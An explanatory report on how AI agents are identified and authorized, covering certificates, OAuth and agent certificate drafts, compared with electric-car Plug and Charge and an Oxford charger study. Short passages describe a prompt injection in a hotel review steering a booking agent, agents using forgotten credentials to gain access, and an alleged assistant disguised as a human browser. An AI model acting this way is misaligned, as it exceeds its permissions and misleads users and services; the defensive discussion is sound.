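# Identity and authorization for autonomous AI agents, with lessons from electric-car charging and card payments

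## Certificates, tokens and agents that act for a user

Identity and authorization for AI agents is the part of computer security that establishes whose agent is making a request and decides what that agent may do. An agent here is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal with little step-by-step human direction. The user is the person or organization it acts for, and the agent operator is the organization that runs it and holds its keys. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance (an industry body for login standards), writes that agents already book travel, compare prices and complete purchases. He adds that merchants and banks still lack a reliable way to confirm that such an agent has authority to act, and for whom.

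A small case contains most of the difficulty. A user asks an assistant to book a hotel room for one night, for at most €300. The assistant finds a room and sends a booking request to the hotel, which has never dealt with the assistant's operator. The two have no contract, no shared account system and no past dealings to go by. The hotel is the relying party, meaning whoever must decide whether to accept a credential, and a credential is any data that someone shows to prove identity or permission. Before it commits the room, the hotel has to find out:

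- who is asking, that is, which agent and which agent operator;
- for whom the agent is asking;
- within what limits the agent may book, including the €300 and the single night;
- whether the permission still stands, since the user may have changed plans an hour ago;
- who pays if the booking turns out to be wrong.

At a front desk, a passport and a payment card settle most of these points. Over a network, the hotel has only the data in the request, and anyone can type any name into it.

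### Keys and signatures

A cryptographic key pair consists of a private key, which its owner keeps secret, and a related public key, which anyone may know. The owner uses the private key to compute a digital signature on a message. Anyone who has the public key can use it to check the signature but not to produce one.

A toy version of RSA, one widely used method, shows how this is possible. It uses the primes 3 and 11, whose product is 33. The public key consists of 33 and the exponent 3, and the private key is the exponent 7. The signer first reduces the message to a short number, called a hash, with a hash function. Nobody can feasibly work back from a hash to a message or find two messages with the same hash. Suppose the hash is 4. The signer computes 4⁷ = 16,384 and divides by 33, and the remainder, 16, is the signature. The verifier computes 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33, and gets a remainder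 of 4, which matches the hash. If someone had altered the message in transit so that its hash became 5, the two numbers would not match.

To forge a signature, an attacker needs the private exponent, 7. Anyone who knows the primes 3 and 11 can calculate it by finding the number that, when multiplied by the public exponent 3, leaves a remainder of 1 on division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Anyone can factor 33, but real keys typically use products with more than 600 digits, which nobody can factor in practice.

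A valid signature is evidence that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message. It does not hide the message or stop an attacker from recording it and sending it again, so a copied booking order would verify a second time. NIST's *Glossary*, part of the US standards agency's guidelines on digital identity, includes both limits in its definition of a digital signature. The usual remedy for resent messages is a challenge-response protocol, in which the hotel sends the assistant a fresh random number, the assistant signs it, and the hotel checks the result. An old recording is useless because the next challenge will be different.

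### Certificates and how a verifier checks a chain

So far the hotel knows that whoever sent the request holds a certain private key, but not whose key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a named party. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008) specifies the format generally used on the internet. An X.509 certificate contains its subject's name and public key, the issuer's name, a serial number, and the dates between which it is valid. The issuer, a certification authority, signs all of this. Because any alteration breaks the signature, a certificate can safely be sent over untrusted networks and kept in unsecured storage.

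The hotel now needs the authority's public key to check the authority's signature, and it must be sure that this key is genuine too. No relying party can hold an assured key for every authority, so it holds a few and verifies the others' keys through a chain of certificates. The chain starts with a root authority, an organization whose key relying parties trust without further proof. The root signs certificates for intermediate authorities, which sign end certificates for parties such as web servers or, in the hotel's case, the assistant. This arrangement also lets the root authority keep its key offline most of the time.

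Suppose the assistant sends the hotel its own certificate together with that of the intermediate authority which issued it. The hotel's software already holds the name and public key of the root, and proceeds downward:

1. It takes the intermediate's certificate and makes four checks. The signature must verify under the root's public key, the current time must fall within the validity dates, nobody may have revoked the certificate (that is, withdrawn it before it expires), and the issuer's name must be the root's name.
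2. It confirms that the certificate marks its subject as an authority with the right to issue further certificates.
3. It now adopts the intermediate's name and public key in place of the root's, and repeats the four checks on the assistant's certificate.
4. It sends a challenge, and verifies the response with the public key in the assistant's certificate.

The last step, the challenge, is separate from the chain check and is the only one that confirms the certificate belongs to the party presenting it. Certificates are public, so anyone could present the assistant's.

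Cooper and colleagues give four general conditions for a chain of *n* certificates. The root issued certificate 1; for every *x* from 1 to *n* − 1, the subject of certificate *x* is the issuer of certificate *x* + 1; certificate *n* is the one being checked; and every certificate was valid at the relevant time. The root's own certificate does not count, so *n* is 2 in the hotel's case. Without the mark in step 2, the holder of any end certificate could sign a new one in the name of a bank, and the forged certificate's chain would still meet all four conditions.

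The hotel cannot use this procedure to check the root, so it must get the root's key by a separate, trustworthy route, usually with its software. Web browsers, for example, come with a list of roots that their makers chose. Agents have no shared list like this. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) surveyed products that issue and verify agent identities and found that they use incompatible credential formats and different roots. The assistant may therefore present a valid chain that leads to a root the hotel doesn't recognize, which makes the chain useless to the hotel.

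### Tokens and the OAuth exchange

Even if the hotel accepts the certificate chain, the chain only ties a name to a key. It doesn't include the €300 or the user's wishes. Most online services handle permissions with a token, a usually short-lived credential that grants its holder access to a particular service. The standard way to obtain one is OAuth.

OAuth was developed to replace the practice of giving one service the password to an account on another. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this practice: the outside service had to store the password, gained far more access than it needed, and kept that access until the owner changed the password, which also cut off every other service using it. The practice has returned with agents. In *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post of August 2026, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo describe people giving agents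 their personal and workplace credentials as a common pattern. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure of 45.6% for the share of organizations that run agents on shared API keys, which are fixed secret strings that give any program presenting them access to a service.

OAuth separates four roles: the owner of the account, the client (the application that wants access), the authorization server that issues tokens, and the resource server that holds what the client is after. Let the user have a guest account with the hotel. The exchange then runs as follows:

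1. The assistant, as client, asks the hotel's authorization server for permission to book on the user's account.
2. The server directs the user to its own login page, where the user logs in and approves the request. The assistant never handles the password.
3. The server gives the assistant a temporary code that represents the approval.
4. The assistant authenticates itself to the server and exchanges the code for an access token.
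5. The assistant presents the token to the hotel's booking system, which validates it and makes the booking.

The token carries a lifetime and a scope, which is the set of actions, resources, amounts and times that a credential permits. The token may be a reference that the booking system looks up, or a block of signed data that the system can check for itself, much like a certificate. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) provides a field for the scope but leaves the authorization server or an extension of the standard to define its values. A cap of €300 is therefore enforceable only if the hotel has defined one.

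OAuth 2.1, a draft by Hardt and colleagues, combines the 2012 standard with later security fixes. The working group responsible for it aims to submit it for approval in December 2026. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) note that the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and outside tools, already follows the draft. The scopes used with MCP are coarse, according to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026).

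The exchange also depends on two conditions that the original case does not meet. The user needs an account with the hotel or with an authorization server the hotel accepts, and that server needs a way to authenticate the assistant in step 4. Both must be arranged beforehand. Extensions such as token exchange, in which a server swaps one token for another, can pass permission on to other services, but they also need a server that both sides trust.

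### Identification, authentication and authorization

People often confuse identification, authentication and authorization, but each can fail while the others succeed. In identification, the assistant presents an identifier, which is data that belongs to only one entity in a given context, such as "assistant 7 of operator X". In authentication, it proves that the identifier is its own, here with the certificate chain and the signed challenge. In authorization, the hotel decides whether the assistant may book this room for this guest at this price.

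If the authenticated assistant asks for a €450 suite, the hotel should refuse, because proving its identity doesn't extend its permission. A stolen token creates the reverse problem. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, so a thief can make a booking within the token's scope without the hotel learning who sent the request. Hardt and colleagues state that OAuth is "an authorization protocol, not an authentication protocol". Services that treat a valid token as proof of the user's identity are therefore relying on something outside the standard.

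The hotel needs to identify both the agent and the user. When the agent logs in with the user's password, the hotel authenticates only the user and may never notice that an agent is involved. NIST regards this problem as harder to fix for consumer services than inside a company, because the hotel has little or no control over the agents its guests choose.

Contracts and law, not certificates or tokens, determine who pays for a wrong booking. Otsuka and colleagues reported in April 2026 that they had found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents.

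### What an agent changes

All of this would work equally well for an ordinary program, such as a travel site's booking script. The script's programmer decided in advance which requests it can send, so a hotel that knows the script knows roughly what to expect. An agent, however, works out its own steps. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent turns a goal in plain language into a plan, picks tools by reading their descriptions, and revises the plan as results come back. Several rounds of planning and several retrieved documents may therefore separate the user's original sentence from the booking request the hotel receives. The paper concludes that a system should decide on permission at each action rather than rely on one broad grant at the start. NIST warns that an agent pursuing its goal may also try unexpected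 tools, or come across forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access.

An agent also reads text that strangers wrote. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in such text, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. For instance, a hotel review might tell booking assistants to choose the most expensive suite. The attacker doesn't need to steal a key, because the agent already has valid credentials.

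Operators can also run many instances of the same model at once, and Otsuka and colleagues point out that nothing enforces the uniqueness of each instance unless its credential is tied to particular hardware. They also stress that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input. A credential can therefore establish what an agent is without establishing what it will do next.

Finally, an agent can start other agents and pass work to them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says agents are riskier than the automated accounts companies already run because they can do this and because they choose actions based on inputs the developer never saw. The user's assistant might give the search to one agent and the payment to another, and the hotel would deal only with the last agent. This is delegation, which means giving an agent some of a user's authority while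 keeping the two separately named. If those names aren't passed along with the work, the hotel can no longer trace the booking to the person who asked for it.

### Why look at charging and cards

The NIST project that Booth and colleagues propose concentrates on the easier case of agents inside an enterprise, where one organization has more control over both the agents and the systems they reach. It leaves external agents from untrusted sources, the kind the hotel faces, for a possible later phase.

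In electric-car charging and card payments, businesses have for years served customers whose contract is with another company, often one the business has never dealt with directly. Both industries had to agree on who may issue credentials, how to withdraw them and who bears a loss, and both have operated long enough for weaknesses to show. The comparison is limited because a driver decides to charge the car and a cardholder decides what to buy, whereas an assistant booking a room chooses the room itself.

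## What an agent's identity identifies

The identifier "assistant 7 of operator X" could refer to a trained model, a program built around that model, one or more running copies of the program, the company that runs them, or the user who wants a hotel room. A hotel that receives this identifier learns something different in each case.

Standards for ordinary software also leave open whether an identifier names a piece of software or one particular instance of it. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports on a San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, where participants discussed the identifiers that OAuth gives to client applications. Flanagan concedes that the field has "not always been terribly precise" about which of the two such an identifier names.

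### Model, build, instance, operator, user

A model is a set of numerical weights and the architecture that uses them. An identifier for it, such as a hash of the weights, would let the hotel look up test results and known defects. But the hotel never receives the weights, so it can't compute the hash and has to trust the operator's claim about which model is running. The closest thing a model has to an identity document is its model card, where the developer describes its training data, intended use and test results. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a model card is only a disclosure, with no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model matches it. The same model may also power both a cautious travel assistant and a fraudster's bot.

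The software build is the model plus whatever the operator has put around it: its standing instructions (the system prompt), the tools it may call, and the code that connects them. An identifier for the build shows what the operator set the agent up to do, but not which copy is calling or what that copy has read since it started. A prompt injection in a hotel review can change the agent's behavior without changing any file in the build. Otsuka and colleagues place most identity-related weaknesses at this level, because instructions, tools and credentials can all change while the model stays the same.

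An instance is one running copy on one machine. Its identifier lets the hotel match a request to a log entry, or ask the operator to stop a copy that keeps booking the same room. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identifiers at this level, down to a single chat session, with information about the underlying system attached for anyone dealing with the instance. From the identifier alone, they would learn little beyond which copy it is.

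The agent operator's name gives the hotel someone to bill, complain to or sue, but it doesn't distinguish among the operator's agents or among the customers they serve. The user's name shows whose booking it is, but not whether the user or software made the request. The hotel may not need the user's name at all. Flanagan notes that a service can establish an agent's authority to act without learning who granted it.

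### Four hard cases

If operator X replaces the assistant's model overnight but keeps the name, the assistant's key and certificate still verify. If the hotel had come to trust the assistant after a month of good bookings, that trust was based on the old model. A model identifier would change, as would a build identifier that covered the model. An instance identifier might not, because many agents call a model on another company's servers, and the program on the operator's own machine keeps running through the switch.

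Now suppose the operator runs a thousand copies of the agent, all with the same model and build. If the hotel lets each agent hold two rooms and counts by instance, the copies can hold 2,000 rooms. If it counts by build or by operator, they can hold only two in total, even when they serve a thousand different guests. The limit works as intended only if the hotel counts by user, and none of the other identifiers shows who the user is. If the copies share a key, the hotel can't tell them apart, and withdrawing the key to stop one copy stops them all.

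If a sub-agent runs for only two minutes, any registration step that waits for a person will take longer than the job. If the sub-agent makes a wrong booking, the guest may not discover it until check-in weeks later, when the identifier no longer refers to anything running. Somebody therefore has to keep a record that connects the sub-agent to its operator and user.

In the last case, the operator certifies an assistant on Monday as a search tool and gives it a payment tool on Tuesday. The certificate remains valid because the issuer signed a name and a key, and neither has changed. The operator could put a hash of the instructions and tool list into the certificate, but then every edit would require a new certificate, even fixing a typo. The hotel would see that something had changed but not whether the change mattered.

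The operator's name stays accurate in all four cases, but it can't single out a faulty copy, so most designs combine it with a narrower identifier.

### Workload identities

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an established standard for naming running programs, which engineers call workloads. When a program starts, it requests a credential from a local identity service. The service looks at facts that the program can't easily fake, such as the machine it runs on and the packaged software image it started from. It checks these against the operator's list and issues a short-lived certificate or token. The program doesn't need a password or API key to get this credential, so it has none to leak. An IETF working group called WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is building on this approach for requests that cross several systems.

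The method suits copies and short-lived sub-agents because the service can issue credentials without a person's involvement. Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards, regulations and guidelines for agent identity and rated only SPIFFE and WIMSE, which they treated as one entry, ready for production. They also note that these cover identity but not authorization, and that a workload credential "authenticates the container and not the content". If the assistant loads its instructions from a database, an operator can rewrite them and the software image will still pass inspection. AIMS, an individual proposal to the WIMSE group, would add rules for an agent's whole life cycle and credentials that carry two identities. Its security sections were still unwritten in April 2026.

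### A certificate profile for agents

Sharif (2026), in *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity*, takes the ordinary certificate format and adds an extension with facts about the agent. The document is one person's draft, and no IETF working group has adopted it. Its specimen is a certificate for an agent called "procurement-bot", with Samsung Electronics as the owner, a Korean certification authority as the issuer, and a validity period from July 20, 2026 to July 20, 2027. The certificate also contains a SPIFFE identifier, made up of the owner's domain and the agent's name. The extension has nine fields:

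| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| agentVersion | The version of the extension's format, not of the agent |
| trustLevel | A number from 0 to 4; an agent needs at least 3 to make purchases |
| capabilities | Permitted actions, such as "read_data" or "pay"; an empty list leaves only the trust level as a limit |
| ownerOrganization | The organization accountable for the agent |
| platformIdentifier | The system that manages the agent |
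| maxDelegationDepth (optional) | How many further generations of agents may follow from this one |
| killSwitchURI (optional) | An address for ordering the agent to stop |
| agentClass (optional) | A category, such as 2 for financial agents |
| signingKeyHash (optional) | The hash of a separate key that the agent uses to sign messages |

None of these fields identifies the user, the model or the current instructions. The draft reserves code numbers for a model name and an agent version, but doesn't explain how a certificate should carry them. An operator could therefore replace the model the day after issue and keep using the specimen certificate for the rest of the year. The draft recommends shorter-lived certificates for agents with shorter jobs, down to one hour for a single task. An hour is still thirty times as long as the two-minute sub-agent exists, and even the five-minute allowance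 for clocks that disagree is longer than that.

The issuer's signature also covers claims that the issuer may not have checked. Under Sharif's rules, the issuer must verify that an authorized platform made the request on the owner's behalf, and that the owner controls the domain in the agent's identifier. It must also check that the listed capabilities have the correct form, but not that they are accurate. A certificate may therefore include "pay" based only on the platform's own statement. The draft also forbids a relying party from accepting another organization's trust levels or capabilities unless someone has explicitly set up trust between the two. The hotel has no such arrangement with the assistant's operator, so it can learn little from the certificate beyond the agent's name and owner.

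The extension is "non-critical", so older software that doesn't recognize it ignores it and still accepts the certificate. That makes adoption easier, but a hotel with such software would miss any limits in the extension. The draft also gives two different code numbers for the extension, so two programs that follow different passages might not find it in each other's certificates.

### Signed requests and legal entities

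Web Bot Auth, another proposal at the IETF, puts the identification into each web request. The operator publishes its public keys at a fixed location on its own domain. The agent signs selected parts of every request, including the target site's name and an expiry time, and adds a pointer to the keys. The site fetches the keys, checks the signature, and learns which domain's key signed the request. Because the signature covers the site's name, a shop that receives the request can't reuse it at another shop.

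None of this requires the hotel to have dealt with the operator before. But a domain costs very little, so a valid signature from an unfamiliar domain is weak evidence of good conduct. The signature also doesn't identify the model, the build or the user.

Stronger evidence about the operator requires someone to check that a real organization exists. Sharif defines four grades of certificate. For the lowest, the authority verifies only the agent's name and key. For the second, it also verifies the identity of the organization that operates the agent, and for the third, it investigates the organization and the agent's circumstances more deeply. The fourth is for agents that run without a human operator, but the authority must still verify the organization that deployed them.

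### Whether the agent needs a name of its own

NIST argues that agents should be "first-class entities with their own unique identifiers", credentials and permissions, all tied to the identity of the user or system that operates them. When an agent uses a user's login, the logs record both the user's and the agent's actions under the user's name. The user can then deny placing a real order by blaming the agent, or be blamed for an order the agent placed on its own.

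According to NIST's August post, enterprises and identity vendors agree that agents should have separate identities. The post draws on responses to Booth and colleagues, who asked in February 2026 how organizations might identify agents and what data about them is essential. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) puts the number of formal responses at more than 600. NIST's cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, has since announced a summary of the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"). *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published in October, sets out principles for building such systems.

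Practice is well behind: Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organizations treated agents as independent identities. The survey covers how organizations set up agents internally. It doesn't measure how many agents identify themselves to the websites they visit, the figure that would matter to the hotel.

The opposing view is that only the accountable organization needs a name. An agent is not a legal person, so it can't owe money or be sued, and any claim has to end with a person or company. Persona (2026), an identity-verification company, told NIST that an audit trail has to link each action to the verified person or organization that authorized it. Without that link, the records show what happened but not who is accountable. Separate names for agents also add to an already large administrative burden. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of corporate systems in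 which non-human identities, such as service accounts and keys, outnumbered human ones by 144 to 1.

An agent's name is not enough for accountability, but it is still useful, because a hotel that knows only the operator can't block one faulty copy without blocking every customer of that operator. NIST's version meets both needs by tying the agent's identifier to a responsible party. The hotel could manage with just the operator's verified name and a reference number that the operator can trace to a particular instance and user. The number need not mean anything to the hotel, and it can be different at the next hotel.

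### What a lasting identifier reveals

Whether an agent's identifier changes matters a good deal for privacy. A personal assistant may serve one user for years, so a permanent identifier for the assistant works as an identifier for that user. A hotel, a pharmacy and a recruitment site that all receive the same identifier can combine their records, even if none of them receives a name.

Using an agent also reveals more about a person than browsing does. Flanagan compares a record that somebody visited several airline websites with a record that somebody told an agent to find a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays under a certain price, and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The second record contains the person's purpose and constraints. No single party to the booking needs all of this information, but systems that pass along a user's intent and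 delegated authority for accountability may let someone assemble it. Using a different identifier at each site would make that harder for the sites, but the operator could still connect everything.

Sharif's draft addresses the privacy of organizations, not users. It recommends that authorities record agent certificates in public logs so that outsiders can spot improper ones, but acknowledges that certificates can reveal how many agents a company has and what they do. Its remedies include giving capabilities vague names and naming a subsidiary instead of the parent company. Both make the certificate less useful to a relying party that wants to know whom it is dealing with.

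### Amazon and Perplexity

A website that can recognize agents can also refuse them or charge them. Flanagan sees a commercial motive for this, because an agent that compares prices and completes a purchase never looks at an advertisement or an offer to upgrade. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose built-in assistant can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon alleged that Perplexity disguised the assistant as a person using Google's Chrome browser, and argued that agents must identify themselves so that a shop can decide whether to admit them. Perplexity replied that the assistant acts at the customer's request, with the customer's login, and so has the same permissions as the customer and no duty to identify itself separately.

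## How electric-car charging lets a car pay at any operator's station

Like the assistant at the hotel, a car at a public charging station requests a service from a business, and a customer of another company will pay. Most drivers handle the payment themselves, with a phone app or a card they hold to a reader. With Plug and Charge, the driver only plugs in the cable, and the car proves to the station which charging contract to bill. ISO 15118, a family of international standards for communication between cars and charging stations, specifies how the car does this.

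### The parties

The driver has a contract with a mobility service provider, which bills its customers for charging at other companies' stations. The station's operator may have no record of the driver. The carmaker gives the car its first certificate. A certificate provisioning service signs new contracts so that the car can recognize them as genuine, and the certificates that stations show to cars trace back to a root authority. The *Interoperability Guide* (2023) from the Charging Interface Initiative (CharIN), an industry association, also describes shared online stores, or pools, where these companies leave certificates for one another to collect.

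The guide treats the car's owner, its user and the paying customer as separate roles, since with a company car they may be three different parties. The contract identifies only the customer. The guide also requires a roaming agreement between the provider and the station operator, so the driver doesn't need a prior relationship with the operator.

### Certificates for the connection and for the payment

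A charging station needs a certificate to show the car that it is genuine and to set up an encrypted connection. The car needs a contract certificate, which ties a public key to the customer's account with the provider. According to *Charge It to My Neighbor* (Löw, Hutzelmann and colleagues, 2025), the two kinds are technically identical but come from separate hierarchies. Keeping them apart lets a car hold several charging contracts without changing the certificate it uses for connections.

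*Self-Sovereign Identity for Electric Vehicle Charging* (Kailus, Kern and Krauß, 2024) describes the certificate structure as four branches, for station operators, provisioning services, carmakers and mobility service providers. Each branch has up to two levels of intermediate authority below its root. Station operators and provisioning services share the V2G (vehicle-to-grid) root, which every participating car must know. Carmakers and mobility service providers may run their own roots, but the V2G root usually signs their intermediate authorities as well, so a relying party that knows only the V2G root can still check their certificates.

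| Certificate | Issuer | What it identifies | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station | An authority under the V2G root | One charging station | Setting up the connection |
| Vehicle (ISO 15118-20 only) | The carmaker | The car | Setting up the connection |
| Provisioning | The carmaker | The car | Receiving contracts |
| Contract | The mobility service provider | The customer's account | Authorizing payment |
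| Provisioning service | An authority under the V2G root | The provisioning service | Signing contracts on their way to the car |

### How a contract gets into the car

During production, the car generates a key pair in protected hardware. The carmaker issues a provisioning certificate that links the public key to an identifier unique to that car, and uploads a copy of the certificate to a pool. It also installs at least one vehicle-to-grid (V2G) root certificate in the car. The car can now prove its identity, but it cannot yet pay for charging.

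When the driver signs up for Plug and Charge, the provider needs the car's identifier, which the driver might scan as a QR code from the car's screen. The provider uses the identifier to fetch the car's provisioning certificate, opens an account if the customer doesn't have one, and generates a new key pair for the contract. It then issues the contract certificate for the new public key. It must also get the private key to the car without letting anyone else read it.

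It does this with a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each party combines its own private key with the other's public key and both get the same secret. In a toy version, everyone knows the prime 23 and the base 5. The car's private key is 6, so its public key is the remainder when 5⁶ = 15,625 is divided by 23, which is 8. The provider picks a one-time private key, 3, and gets the public key 10 from 5³ = 125. The provider then computes 8³ = 512, and the car computes 10⁶ = 1,000,000. Both leave a remainder of 6 when divided by 23, and that remainder serves as the encryption key. An eavesdropper sees only the public keys, 8 and 10, and with numbers of realistic size can't feasibly work out the secret from them. ISO 15118 applies the same principle with elliptic curves instead of remainders. Only that car can unlock the contract key, because its half of the calculation uses its provisioning key.

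The provider bundles the contract certificate, its chain and the encrypted private key. The car may not have the provider's root certificate, so it might be unable to check a bundle that only the provider had signed. The provisioning service therefore signs the bundle under the V2G root. The bundle goes from a pool to the car over the carmaker's mobile link or through a charging station, sometimes during the first charge. The car checks the signature, decrypts the private key and stores it.

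This procedure has two weaknesses. Because the provider generates the contract key, an attacker with access to the provider's systems could copy it before the car receives it. Anyone who learns a car's identifier could also request that a contract be installed in that car. CharIN suggests that a car keep any new contract inactive until its user approves it.

### One session at the station

Once the contract is in place, the driver plugs in and the two machines exchange messages over the charging cable:

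1. The car asks for an encrypted connection using TLS, the protocol that also protects web traffic. The station sends its certificate and the intermediates above it, and the car checks the chain up to a V2G root that it holds.
2. The station lists the payment methods it accepts. "ExternalPayment" leaves the driver to pay at the station, for instance by credit card. The car selects payment by contract instead.
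3. The car sends its contract certificate and chain in a message called PaymentDetailsReq.
4. The station replies with a challenge of 16 random bytes.
5. The car signs the challenge with the contract's private key and returns it in an AuthorizationReq. The station verifies the signature with the public key from the contract certificate.
6. The station sends the customer's account identifier to its operator's back-end system, which asks the provider to approve the payment. If the provider agrees, charging begins.

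Steps 3 to 5 authenticate the contract, and step 6 authorizes the charge. A customer who has stopped paying bills could pass the signature check and still get no electricity. The operator may use a list of approved accounts instead of sending the provider a live request, so a station with a poor connection can keep working.

The operator can have either the station or the back-end system check the contract certificate's chain, but CharIN makes the operator responsible for making sure one of them does. The signature in step 5 covers only the random bytes and no information about the station. Löw and colleagues exploited this omission to charge one car on another car's contract.

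### From ISO 15118-2 to ISO 15118-20

The session above follows ISO 15118-2, published in 2014. In that edition, TLS is optional except for Plug and Charge. Only the station authenticates itself when the connection opens, and the car does so later by presenting its contract certificate. ISO 15118-20, published in 2022, keeps the payment messages working as before but makes TLS compulsory and requires both sides to authenticate when the connection opens. The car therefore needs a vehicle certificate from its carmaker as well as the contract certificate, which gives the station separate credentials for the machine and for the account that pays.

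The newer edition also uses TLS 1.3 instead of 1.2, and different elliptic curves for its keys. The two editions are incompatible, so a car or charger has to implement both to work with equipment built for either. CharIN's (2026) guide to configuring TLS describes how connections between new cars and existing chargers can fail. A new car offers both TLS versions. Many existing chargers implement only ISO 15118-2, but they use a general-purpose software library that has enabled TLS 1.3 by default for several releases. Such a charger may pick 1.3 and then send a certificate with the older kind of key. Others correctly fall back to 1.2 but choose a curve that only the newer edition allows. In both cases the car ends the connection.

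When several attempts to set up TLS fail, charging often goes ahead without encryption, and the driver has to pay some other way. Neither edition has explicit rules for recovering from such a failure. Some chargers retry by themselves, some cars need the driver to unplug and start again, and some systems just report a lasting fault. CharIN attributes many of the failures to a lack of guidance on combining the editions. It recommends an additional standard, ISO 15118-202, that lets the car and charger compare capabilities before they set up TLS, but expects deployment to take time.

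### The Oxford field study

*Current Affairs*, a University of Oxford study (Szakály, Köhler and Martinovic, 2024), measured how far public chargers actually supported this. It used a portable car emulator, built from a small computer and a modem, that connected to chargers through a 3D-printed socket with only the data and ground pins attached. The emulator ran sessions with different settings and ended each one before any power flowed. Between sessions it disconnected itself electrically, as if a driver had pulled out the plug. It had no valid vehicle certificate for ISO 15118-20, but it could still test for mutual authentication because a charger that implements it requests a certificate from the car during the handshake.

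Researchers tested 325 fast chargers from 26 manufacturers: 144 in the United Kingdom, 117 in Switzerland, 48 in Hungary and 16 in Croatia. The chargers dated from 2013 to mid-2023. All of them accepted unencrypted sessions. Only 12% offered TLS, 6% offered it in a form that met the standard, and none supported ISO 15118-20.

Support for ISO 15118-2 was much higher, at 47% overall and 70% among chargers made in 2023. Most of these chargers implemented that edition's messages but left out TLS, the optional encryption. Of the 56 plugs tested on chargers from 2023, 40 supported ISO 15118-2 but only three offered TLS. Plug and Charge doesn't work without TLS, so the 70% overstates how many chargers could accept a contract.

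The software was not the main obstacle. Chargers from Alpitronic, one of the largest manufacturers, had TLS and Plug and Charge on the Ionity network but neither on other networks. The researchers infer that manufacturers write the software and each network decides whether to turn it on. Certificates were cheap. Hubject, which runs a charging roaming platform and a V2G root, charged €3,900 per company and €0.99 per charger per year. But an operator also has to connect its back-end system and negotiate with carmakers and payment providers.

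Some of the TLS the emulator found had been enabled by accident. One manufacturer's chargers, on two networks, shared just two end certificates, one of which had expired three months before the test. The manufacturer confirmed that it had shipped development software and never meant to enable TLS. Another manufacturer used the same certificate on all its tested devices, and it had expired in 2013, before any of them were built. A third left a debugging feature on, so its chargers sent the session's secret keys unencrypted while setting up the connection.

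A certificate shared by multiple chargers can't identify a specific one, just as a key shared by copies of an agent can't identify a specific copy. Neither of the first two manufacturers advertised Plug and Charge on these devices, which may be why the certificates went unnoticed.

### How far the sample reaches

The researchers picked areas with many chargers and tried to visit every charger there, regardless of brand. The share of a country's fast chargers they covered ranged from 1.1% in the United Kingdom to 6.3% in Hungary. The sample was not random, and chargers of the same make on the same network behaved alike, so the 325 chargers provide far fewer independent observations. The TLS figure depends heavily on which networks operate in the chosen areas.

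Szakály and colleagues tested this by applying their results to the known sizes of British networks. They estimated that 3.1% of chargers there came from networks and manufacturers likely to support TLS, about a quarter of the 12% in their sample. Another 74.5% came from networks that didn't support it, and the rest belonged to networks they hadn't tested. TLS was rare by either measure, but the 12% isn't a reliable estimate of the European average.

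The study also leaves out the slower alternating-current (AC) chargers, which made up 84% of Europe's total. The researchers made no payments, so the study doesn't measure how often Plug and Charge succeeds where a network offers it. They also looked only briefly at cars. Seven of the eight they tested supported ISO 15118-2, and about half of the newly announced models in a public database supported Plug and Charge. Only four of the 146 models due in 2024 supported it under ISO 15118-20.

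### Deployment since the study

More cars now support Plug and Charge. Hubject (2026) reported in February that the service had reached one million vehicles in North America, and in a later company profile it put the total at five million. Hubject, which sells the service, counts cars that are ready for Plug and Charge, whether or not their drivers have ever used it. It acknowledges that almost all the chargers supporting the feature have been fast chargers, even though most charging takes place on AC equipment.

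In December 2025 Löw and colleagues still described Plug and Charge as not widely deployed, but they relied on the Oxford study and their own 2024 review rather than new measurements. They also cited a survey in which drivers preferred Plug and Charge to every other payment method but used it least.

European law is now changing what manufacturers build. Since January 8, 2026, new or refurbished public charging points have had to support the first edition of ISO 15118, and from January 1, 2027, they must support ISO 15118-20, according to *Technische Anforderungen an Betreiber von Ladeinfrastruktur gemäß AFIR* (2026), a summary from Nationale Leitstelle, Germany's national charging-infrastructure center. VDE's *New EU requirements for charging stations* (2025) adds that the 2027 rule applies to private charging points.

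According to the German summary, operators that offer a service such as Plug and Charge must support both editions, which implies that the service is optional. But ISO 15118-20 has no unencrypted mode, so new chargers will need working certificates even if their operators never accept a contract. Older chargers can stay as they are until they are refurbished. The Oxford percentages are weak evidence about equipment built under the new rules.

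### What the design achieves and what it costs

Where everything is in place, a station can check a driver's contract with a provider in another country, even if the driver has never used that station before and has no app, card or account. The driver only has to plug in, and before delivering any electricity, the operator learns whether the provider will pay.

Setting up the certificates takes a lot of coordination. The car must hold a V2G root, and the station needs a certificate under that same root. The provisioning service must sign the contract under a root the car holds. If the service can't determine which roots those are, CharIN's guide suggests signing several versions of the bundle to improve the odds that the car will accept one. The operator must also hold the provider's root. If the carmaker replaces the car's provisioning certificate and changes the identifier, the provider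 must reissue the contract.

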